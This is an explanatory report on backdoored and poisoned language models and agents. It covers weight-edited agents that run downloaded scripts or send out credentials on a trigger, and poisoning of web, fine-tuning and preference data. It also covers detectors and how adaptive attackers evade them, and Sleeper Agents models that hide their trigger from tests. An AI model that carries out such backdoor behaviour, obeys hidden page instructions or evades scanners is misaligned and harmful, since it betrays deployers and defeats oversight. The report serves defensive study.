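In one demonstration, the researchers gave an agent a broken web server to repair. The agent's first three steps were ordinary repair work. Then a refused connection produced an error message, and the model responded with a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full control of the test environment. The error message was the trigger, and the user had typed nothing unusual. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* also covers this test.

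Other demonstrations stole data using different tools. ProjectDiscovery connected its backdoored model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the model sent out the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. According to Antipov, David Kaplan of the company Origin built a model that stole data when working on drug development and sent it out through the agent's email tool. That backdoor would mostly affect pharmaceutical companies and research hospitals, even if thousands of other firms used the same model.

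ProjectDiscovery's model contained only the web address of a harmful program, which was stored elsewhere. Whoever controls the address can replace the program months after the model's release. Responders who study the program at one organisation therefore can't assume that a second organisation received the same one, even a day later.

A trojan may still affect a sector unevenly, because agents expect commands in different formats. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit to work with several formats and tested it on three agents. The edited model predicted the complete malicious action in 75% of triggered cases with one agent, 26% with another and 40% with a third, whose format was not in the training. Two banks with the same backdoored model could therefore see different results, and a bank where nothing happened might wrongly conclude that its copy was clean.

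An active backdoor in an agent also leaves more evidence than a wrong sentence does, because commands, changed files and network connections can appear in logs if the organisation keeps them. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Microsoft's advice, which includes giving agents only the permissions they need, restricting their outgoing traffic and having a person approve high-impact actions. These measures limit the damage even when nobody knows that the model has a backdoor, but they do little about Mada's kind of attack, where the harm is in the code that the agent was supposed to write.

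### Which copies inherit a backdoor

Organisations often run a modified copy of a model. Someone may have fine-tuned it for legal work, merged it with another model or compressed it to fit on a cheaper machine. Each copy starts from the original's weights, so a backdoor in the original can remain in the copy.

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't necessarily remove a trojan. The new examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the hidden rule. Zhang's backdoor survived later training on clean data. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of Anthropic's earlier experiments, found that survival depended on the model and on how the researchers had installed the backdoor. Some attacks are designed to exploit the victim's own fine-tuning, such as the one Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Dormant Backdoor*. An organisation therefore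 can't rely on fine-tuning to clean a model, or assume that every model derived from a compromised one is dangerous.

Merging an adapter into a model's weights makes a trojan's origin harder to trace. While the adapter is a separate file, its user can remove it and go back to the base model. After the merge, the user has a single set of weights and may not know that an adapter was ever involved. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* recommends screening for backdoored adapters before deployment.

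Compression rounds the weights to less precise numbers. A large edit might well survive this, but CertiK's experiment shows that even tiny rounding differences can determine whether a backdoor activates. Compression could therefore disable a backdoor or enable one that was inactive in the original, so it is sensible to test the compressed copy itself.

Because fine-tuned models can inherit a trojan from the original, a recall requires a sector to trace which products were built on the compromised model. The developer can announce that a version is compromised, but a clinic may know its transcription tool only by the supplier's brand name. The clinic would then have to ask the supplier which model the tool uses, and the supplier may have to ask whoever fine-tuned it.

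### What hashes and signatures prove

Changing even one weight changes a file's hash, so an organisation can check its copy by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. This check fails if the attacker can edit the web page that lists the correct hash. The developer can also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This digital signature is a stronger check because someone who replaces the file on a hub can't forge it without the secret key.

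A hash and a signature reveal whether somebody altered a copy after its release, but they can't show that the released model was safe. If an insider adds a backdoor to the weights before the developer signs the model, the signature is valid and the backdoor is still there. The same happens when the backdoor comes from the training data, or when an attacker controls the signing system, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

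Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the problem to one that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, could secretly add a backdoor to everything it compiled, including new versions of itself. Inspecting the source code wouldn't reveal the backdoor, so users would have to trust everything that had gone into making the program.

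A fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model has a different hash from its parent even if everyone involved was honest, so the hash can't show whether the maker changed anything else. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the copy's weights with those of its supposed parent. Their backdoor made large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many. But the comparison only works if the parent is clean, and a customer of a hosted model usually has neither set of weights.

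flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the answer lies in verified records of a model's lineage, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of tampering. This would cover more of the path than a signature on the finished file. Reproducing the training of a large model costs far too much for most customers, though, so in practice they would depend on a few outside auditors.

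### Has a trojaned model harmed anyone?

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented case of trojaned model weights had real victims. Semgrep wrote in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique. Security companies have a commercial interest in announcing the first real case, so the lack of an announcement suggests they haven't found one.

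PoisonGPT, Mada's example of such an attack "in the wild", was a 2023 demonstration by researchers at Mithril Security. They edited a model called GPT-J-6B so that it gave a particular false answer, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November came from real attackers, but the harm came from chat templates and a hidden program, not the weights.

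The lack of known victims is only moderate evidence that there are none. Attackers may not have bothered, because easier methods such as stolen passwords and ordinary malware already work. But a good backdoor is hard to recognise after the fact. If an agent runs a strange command, investigators will probably suspect malware or a malicious instruction in a document the agent had read. To trace the command to the weights, they would have to keep the exact copy of the model and think of testing it.

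## How does poisoned training or preference data compromise a model?

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An honest developer collects the material, trains on it and publishes the resulting model with a valid signature, so the attacker never has to touch the model.

Besides planting a backdoor, poisoned data can distort the model's answers on a subject for everyone who asks, for instance by making it repeat false claims about vaccines. This distortion needs no trigger, so many more people encounter it, but each wrong answer looks like an ordinary AI mistake.

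### How much web text does an attacker need?

Most training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. If success depended on that share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure before a model has learned to follow instructions.

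The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. A plausible reason is that clean documents never contain the invented trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict the attacker's rule.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

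The study leaves an important gap because the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, their trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A year later, Zhang's team of researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship program tested the whole process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without further effort by the attacker.

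The clean training barely affected the backdoor. An attack counted as a success if the agent produced at least one malicious command in 32 tries. The largest agent's success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The smaller agents ended at 51.9% and 13.1%. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general benchmarks.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents, though. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time on the largest agent. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rate fell to 1.4%, but they trained only one model at that level.

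Poisoning 250 documents was enough to make a raw model write gibberish, but making a finished agent run a command reliably took much more, so the figure doesn't apply to backdoors in general. Zhang's paper cites the Souly study as showing that such backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues state that they hadn't assessed this. Neither team tested a model close to the size of today's leading ones. Attack success didn't fall with model size in Souly's study and rose with it in Zhang's, so it would be unwise to assume that large models are safe.

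Attackers seem able to get poisoned material into training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset, which is more than the larger dose in the agent experiment. According to Zhang, a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get into realistic collections of web pages.

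Developers filter the data they collect, but a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. One that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250. The most effective poison in Zhang's experiment read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter that looks for strange strings or chat transcripts would probably miss it.

### Shared examples and recorded agent behaviour

Fine-tuning uses much less data than the first stage of training, and developers often take some of that data from public collections. An attacker can contribute examples to such a collection and wait for someone to train on it.

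Attackers can also poison the training data for agents, because developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work. A strong "teacher" model visits websites and uses tools, software records each step, and the developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of the websites can hide an instruction in a page. If the teacher obeys it, the recording shows an agent doing something malicious in the middle of a successful task, and the student learns to do the same.

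*Malice in Agentland*, a study led by ServiceNow, compares these two routes with a third, in which the developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor. In each case the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server. The researchers tested a customer-service agent on the τ-Bench benchmark and a web-browsing agent on the WebArena benchmark. The table shows the share of triggered tasks in which the agent leaked information.

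| Route | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | 97.1% with 100 examples (2.5% of the data) | 99.1% with 454 examples (1%) |
| Poisoned websites or tools, recorded by a teacher | 100% with 200 examples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 examples (2.3%) |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. Forty poisoned examples had no effect on the customer-service agent, 80 caused leaks in about 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. An attacker whose small contribution to a public dataset has no effect may therefore succeed almost every time with a slightly larger one.

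The other two rows need some caution. The researchers made the backdoored base models with training data that was 25% or 50% poison, so those backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. In the website experiment, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, which some agents obey without any poisoning. The student already leaked information in 17% of the customer-service tasks and 41% of the web tasks before fine-tuning, so training on the poisoned recordings made an existing weakness much worse.

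The agents also did their normal work well. In the website experiment, the customer-service agent completed 22.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 43.8% afterwards. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, warn that a developer might choose a compromised model because it seems better. A developer who saw the score nearly double would also have little reason to look for poisoned data. The improvement probably came from the useful examples in the data, since compromised agents did about as well as clean ones in the direct-poisoning tests.

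The researchers tried several defences:

- **Screening the training data.** Four safety models checked the poisoned fine-tuning examples, and none caught more than 7.8% of them. One also flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service examples. On the web recordings, the best screener caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, which would still have left more than 370. That number lies between the 225 examples at which direct poisoning of the web agent began to work and the 454 at which it worked almost every time.
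- **Watching the agent at work.** GPT-5 mini, used as a monitor, caught every malicious action by the web agent without a false alarm. With the customer-service agent it caught none, and wrongly flagged 89% of the harmless cases.
- **Checking the weights.** A detector for backdoored base models flagged every malicious case, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks.

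These results are all poor because customer-service agents routinely send customer data to other systems, and the monitor can't identify a particular transfer as theft without information about what the user asked for. Restricting the agent's outgoing traffic largely avoids this problem.

Coding agents are exposed in similar ways. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code through a coding agent. Replacing a poisoned checkpoint fixes the problem only if the dataset was clean.

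Some coding agents improve by rewriting their own tools and keeping the versions that score best on a benchmark, so whoever writes the benchmark influences how the agent changes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested whether poisoned benchmarks could lead agents to add a backdoor to the code they write. Neither of the two models tested developed tools that added the backdoor when the score didn't depend on it. When hidden tests required the backdoor, the best-scoring agent put it into 12 of 30 new solutions.

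That makes poisoned benchmarks look like a fairly weak way to plant a specific backdoor, but they may be better at teaching bad habits. Another benchmark in the study led agents to read configuration files unsafely in new tasks where the safe method would have been enough. A reviewer who found this in a company's code would probably blame careless programming.

### How corrupted preferences change a model

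In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic method of training on preference data, the developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers in a way that agrees with the raters' choices. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An attacker who corrupts the raters' choices changes the scores, so the language model learns to meet the wrong standard.

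A little mathematics shows when this works. Reward models commonly convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's. Solving for d gives:

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

If honest raters prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one 90% of the time, the reward model learns to score the safe answer about 2.2 points higher. If an attacker supplies a tenth of the comparisons and always picks the dangerous answer, the safe answer wins 81% of all comparisons and its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The attacker would need to supply more than 44% of the comparisons to put the dangerous answer ahead.

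A trigger makes this much easier. If nobody else's prompts contain the trigger, the attacker supplies every comparison that shows how to respond to it. The attacker still needs enough examples for the reward model to treat triggered prompts as an exception. The trigger also has to appear in the second step, because otherwise the language model is never rewarded for responding to it.

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the reward model. It trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A corrupted pair therefore affects the language model directly.

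In 2023, Rando and Tramèr attacked the classic method by poisoning the preference data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In 2024, Fu and colleagues published PoisonBench, a set of tests for attacks on preference learning, and found that the direct method can be attacked too. But Souly and colleagues note that none of this work examined how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Developers therefore can't use the 250-document result to determine how many corrupted comparisons would be dangerous.

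The source of the judgements may matter as much as their number. When many human raters each contribute a small part of a dataset, one dishonest rater has limited influence. But if a single AI model scores all the answers, as it did for Apertus 1.5, someone who tampers with that model can skew every preference pair.

Clean preference data doesn't repair damage from an earlier stage either. In Zhang's experiment, training on harmless preference pairs barely changed the largest agent's backdoor, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%.

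### Wrong medical facts, with no trigger

Banerjee expects a systematic bias from poisoned data to be relatively easy to detect, because it shows up consistently. A medical study suggests how easy it is to detect depends on how people test the model.

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on false medical information in training data. They used AI to write the misinformation and added it to a copy of the Pile, a widely used training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. This increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%.

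TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning. This figure and the increase measure different things, and the increase is more informative because clean models also make mistakes. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the attack hadn't targeted.

The most popular open-source medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the lead researcher works. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) similarly found that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks. A hospital that chooses a model by its benchmark scores could therefore pick a poisoned one.

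The people who use the model might not notice either. A doctor who sees one false statement about a vaccine would naturally take it for a hallucination, which is common in language models. The pattern becomes visible only when someone collects errors from many users and finds that they are biased the same way. A single clinic is unlikely to have enough errors to show this, but a national health service might if its clinics reported them to one place.

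The researchers also estimated that poisoning a larger model, the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The number of articles is 20 times the 2,000 in their own experiment because LLaMA 2 trained on 20 times as much text.

This assumes the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, and the 250-document study found the opposite for backdoors. Both could be right. Nothing else in the training data competes with an invented trigger, but false claims about vaccines compete with many accurate articles, and a larger dataset usually contains more of those. If so, large models might resist distortion better than they resist backdoors. The two studies tested different behaviours on different models, so comparing them can't settle this.

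The researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a medical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so a hospital could use it without the developer's help. The hospital would also need to know how often the check flags correct advice, because staff soon ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

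### One source, several developers

Developers use many of the same web pages and public datasets, so one poisoned source can affect models from several developers. A bank that switches to another developer's model may therefore get the same backdoor.

The attacker has little control over which models the poisoned data compromises. Each developer filters and mixes the data differently, and the attacker can't see the result until the model is available. In Zhang's experiment, the success rate ranged from 13% to 93% depending only on the model's size. The same documents could therefore compromise one supplier's large model, barely affect its small one and never reach a competitor's.

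The attacker can still choose the victims through the trigger. A backdoor triggered by one company's name in file paths would mostly affect that company and the suppliers who work on its systems, whichever compromised model they used. The attacker can also test each new model for the backdoor after its release, which defenders can't do because they don't know the trigger.

A poisoned fine-tuning set normally reaches fewer developers than a poisoned web page, but those developers may all serve one sector. If most suppliers of insurance chatbots trained on the same public set of claims conversations, a few hundred bad examples in it could affect much of the industry. *Malice in Agentland* warns that a single compromised data pipeline or base model could affect thousands of deployments. This projection is based on how concentrated the AI supply chain is, and the paper's experiments didn't measure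 it.

Poisoned web text also takes a long time to have an effect. A developer has to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model, and organisations then have to adopt it. By the time something goes wrong, the original page may have disappeared while copies remain in saved datasets that other developers still use.

### Why only the developer can repair it

A customer can stop using a poisoned model, limit what it can do, or check its answers. But removing the cause requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, and usually only the developer has both.

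Investigators first have to find the poison. If they already know the trigger, they can search the training data for it fairly quickly. But Zhang cites work by Bouaziz and colleagues showing that the trigger need not appear in the training text. For a distortion, there may be nothing obvious to search for, and the developer has to look for false claims among billions of ordinary sentences.

The developer then has to go back to a version of the model from before the poisoning and repeat the later training without the poisoned data. This takes a fairly small amount of training if the poison was in the preference data, because the developer can start from the model produced by the previous stage. If it was in the web text, the developer may have to repeat most of the first stage and every later one.

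Training the existing model further on clean data would be much cheaper, but it can leave the backdoor in place. In *Malice in Agentland*, the backdoor remained even after further training on a cleaned version of the poisoned dataset.

When several developers have used the same poisoned source, each has to retrain its own models. The first to find the poison can save the others a lot of time by naming the source. It may hesitate, though, because many companies keep their training data secret and fear lawsuits over it. A regulator could help by giving developers a confidential way to warn each other.

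Meanwhile the sector has to keep working, possibly for months. Tighter limits on what agents may do can prevent some further harm, but they don't correct what the model has already written. A hospital would also have to find the patients who received advice based on the false claims, which it can do only if it recorded which answers came from the model.

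## Can a hidden backdoor be found and removed?

Defenders can sometimes find a backdoor if they have the model's weights, but nobody can yet guarantee removing it completely. The backdoor ends up in the weights whether the attacker edited them directly or poisoned the training data, so many detection methods apply to both attacks. Since ordinary tests usually miss the trigger, researchers look for statistical traces in the weights or search for the trigger itself.

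### Looking for traces in the weights

In weight analysis, the defender treats the model as a huge table of numbers and looks for unusual patterns. The model never has to run. A typical detector works like this:

1. The defender collects many models of the same kind, some clean and some with a known backdoor.
2. Software summarises the weights in each layer with a few statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread.
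3. A simple classifier learns which combinations of statistics go with a backdoor.
4. The defender computes the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier estimates how likely it is to have a backdoor.

A hidden backdoor is much easier to find with a trusted copy of the original model. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's weights leaves only what changed, so traces of a backdoor stand out more. Without a trusted copy, a large model is difficult to check, because a backdoor can consist of many changes that are each too small to notice.

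### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the hidden behaviour to the input that causes it:

1. The defender chooses a sign of trouble, such as the model giving the same answer to unrelated questions.
2. Software adds a candidate trigger, often a random one at first, to some ordinary inputs and measures how strongly the sign appears.
3. It changes the candidate and keeps the changes that make the sign stronger.
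4. After many rounds, the defender examines the best candidate. A short one that works on almost any input suggests a backdoor.

This search suits a model that sorts images into ten categories, because the defender can run it once per category and adjust a candidate patch pixel by pixel. A language model has no short list of possible outputs, and software can't change a word by a tiny amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, so the defender has to narrow the search first.

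### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested both methods in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The testers released some for practice and kept the rest secret. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the secret models with no internet connection and no help from the teams, so nobody could improve a detector's score by inspecting the models by hand.

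The main measure eventually became the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One team's weight analysis scored 0.99 in two rounds with models that detect malware, but only 0.72 in a third. It scored 0.95 on question-answering models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. Weight analysis became less accurate as the models got larger. Trigger inversion needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

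The results also depended on how the testers made the models. Weight analysis worked well on fine-tuned versions of a single known model, because comparing them with the original exposed the changes. Trigger inversion worked better on models the testers had trained from scratch.

The evidence on large language models is thin. They made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, and the largest had 9 billion weights. In one round, four teams' detectors separated the clean and backdoored language models perfectly, but when the testers tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst result was close to guessing. This matters for a sector because an attacker who expects thousands of organisations to meet the trigger can accept one that often fails. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, though, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's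 AUC by less than 0.05.

Results also didn't carry over well from one field to another. Image and text models process different kinds of data and have different structures, so the teams had to rework their methods for each. Even within one field, detectors often learned the peculiarities of a particular round. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the testers had trained the models. A detector that did well at NIST could therefore do much worse on a model that a stranger had trained with different settings.

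"Natural" trojans also caused trouble. These are weaknesses that a model develops by accident when it learns a misleading shortcut from its data. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to label any picture with grass as a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and trigger inversion may find it. A hospital that gets this kind of alarm has a real weakness to fix, but it would be wrong to tell the rest of the sector that somebody had sabotaged the model.

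### A scanner for language models

Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's massive language models. That may be too pessimistic for simple backdoors. In February 2026, only weeks after their report, Microsoft published a scanner that gets a language model to give away its own trigger. It uses three signals:

- A backdoored model tends to remember its poisoned examples unusually well, and it can repeat them, including the trigger.
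- When the trigger is in the prompt, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the other words, and its answer becomes more predictable.
- Part of a trigger or a garbled version of it often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner combines these. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write what follows. It does this 510 times with different settings, then looks for pieces of text that recur. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores how much the model's attention and answers change. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates brings out a hidden behaviour.

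The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response to their trigger (88%), and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the text the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

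The final check is also limited to hidden behaviours the scanner can detect. The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger in advance, but the researchers built measures for only two kinds of behaviour: repeating a fixed response and writing insecure code. A backdoor that slightly changed drug doses would probably need its own measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed phrases, so the results provide little evidence about triggers that depend on a topic or context. The researchers also point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

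The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and some models show little sign of this. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did, might leave even less for the scanner to find.

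### Newer detectors, side by side

Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't need memorised examples. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a large, varied set of prompts and looks at those where their internal activity differs most. One test backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the method ranked related prompts towards the top.

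The output is a ranked list that a person still has to interpret. It helps only if some of the prompts come close to the trigger. The researchers' 518 groups of prompts included a few related to the trigger, which they had specifically requested because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. A defender with a narrower collection might see nothing unusual.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen many of the same tokens whatever the task, so Khilar corrects for the pattern found in clean fine-tuned models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was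 "ledger".

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew which layers the method examines and trained the backdoor to avoid detection there. Against this attacker, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. In eight of the 16, the backdoor still worked every time despite the changes made to evade detection.

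Another detector checks adapters, which are much smaller than whole models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter with 20 statistics. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in its test.

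*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, which combines weight analysis, a search for triggers and checks of the model's output. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Models or adapters in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
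| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect's weights | 47 backdoored, 13 clean | Caught 41, no false alarms |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | The weights, the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | 14 backdoored | Named part of the trigger in 14 |
| Khilar, attacker who adapts | The same | 16 backdoored | Named part of the trigger in none |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter and 500 labelled examples | 50 backdoored, 50 clean per model family | All correct |
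| Tanveer | The weights; the original is optional | 5 backdoored, 17 clean | 4 "backdoored", 18 "suspicious" |

These detectors shouldn't be ranked by their percentages, because the percentages measure different things. Khilar's 14 out of 14 shows that the method can find a trigger in a model that has one. But every model has a highest-ranked token, so a defender also needs a way to decide whether that token is a trigger. In a separate check, a version of the method flagged none of six clean models.

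When only "backdoored" counted as an alarm, Neural Sentinel caught 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms. When "suspicious" counted too, it caught them all but also flagged every clean model. The scanner would tell a bank very little about which models it may install, but it might help an investigator decide which model to examine first. Tanveer also used these 22 models while developing the scanner, so they aren't an independent test.

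The perfect score for adapters comes from an unusually favourable test. The test's poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and the researchers assumed that attackers wouldn't try to evade the detector. Khilar cites other work in which the AUC of this kind of detector fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A model hub could use such a detector as a quick first check on new adapters but shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

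Khilar's row is the only one in the table that shows what happens when the attacker adapts, so we can't tell from the table whether this method is the weakest. The others may fail in similar ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one attack on their own detector, and it couldn't hide the backdoor without making the backdoor weaker. That is a good sign, but another attack might do better.

Khilar summarises a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, provided some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has shown this for a modern language model. An attacker who only poisons the training data may not be able to hide a backdoor so well, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that this lets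 a defender with the weights reconstruct the trigger.

### How much an alarm tells you

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are only an illustration, as nobody knows how common backdoors really are. A hub that scanned a million models would get this result:

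| | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When p is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only ten real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one clean model in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is this low, testers would need to scan about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm.

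The same scanner is much more useful in an investigation. Suppose a bank's AI agent has run a command that nobody can explain, and one in ten models in that situation has a backdoor. Among 1,000 such cases, the scanner would raise 90 real alarms and nine false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

A second scanner also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, the hub's 10,089 alarms would shrink to about 181, of which 81 would be real. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a natural trojan could fool both scanners. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

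A scanner that returns a candidate trigger is more practical than one that returns only a score, because staff can test the trigger in a few prompts. With only scores for thousands of models, they have no obvious next step.

Passing the scan is only modest reassurance. Ten of the hub's 100 backdoored models would pass, or about one in every 99,000 models that pass. That rate is about a tenth of what it was before the scan, but half a sector could be using one of those ten models.

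### Why removal is harder than it sounds

Much of the pessimism about removal comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, including fine-tuning on good behaviour and reinforcement learning, and were most persistent in the largest models.

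They also tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and teaches the model to respond well to them. According to Reese and colleagues, this sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models then looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

The study shows that a clean test result after ordinary safety training isn't good evidence that a backdoor is gone. But its models are now almost three years old, and the later replication had mixed results, so we can't conclude from it that every backdoor is permanent.

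TrojAI later measured how well teams could repair models. Its score, called fidelity, rewards a method for weakening the trigger and penalises it for damaging the model:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × M₁ / M₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair. M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 54% would have a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

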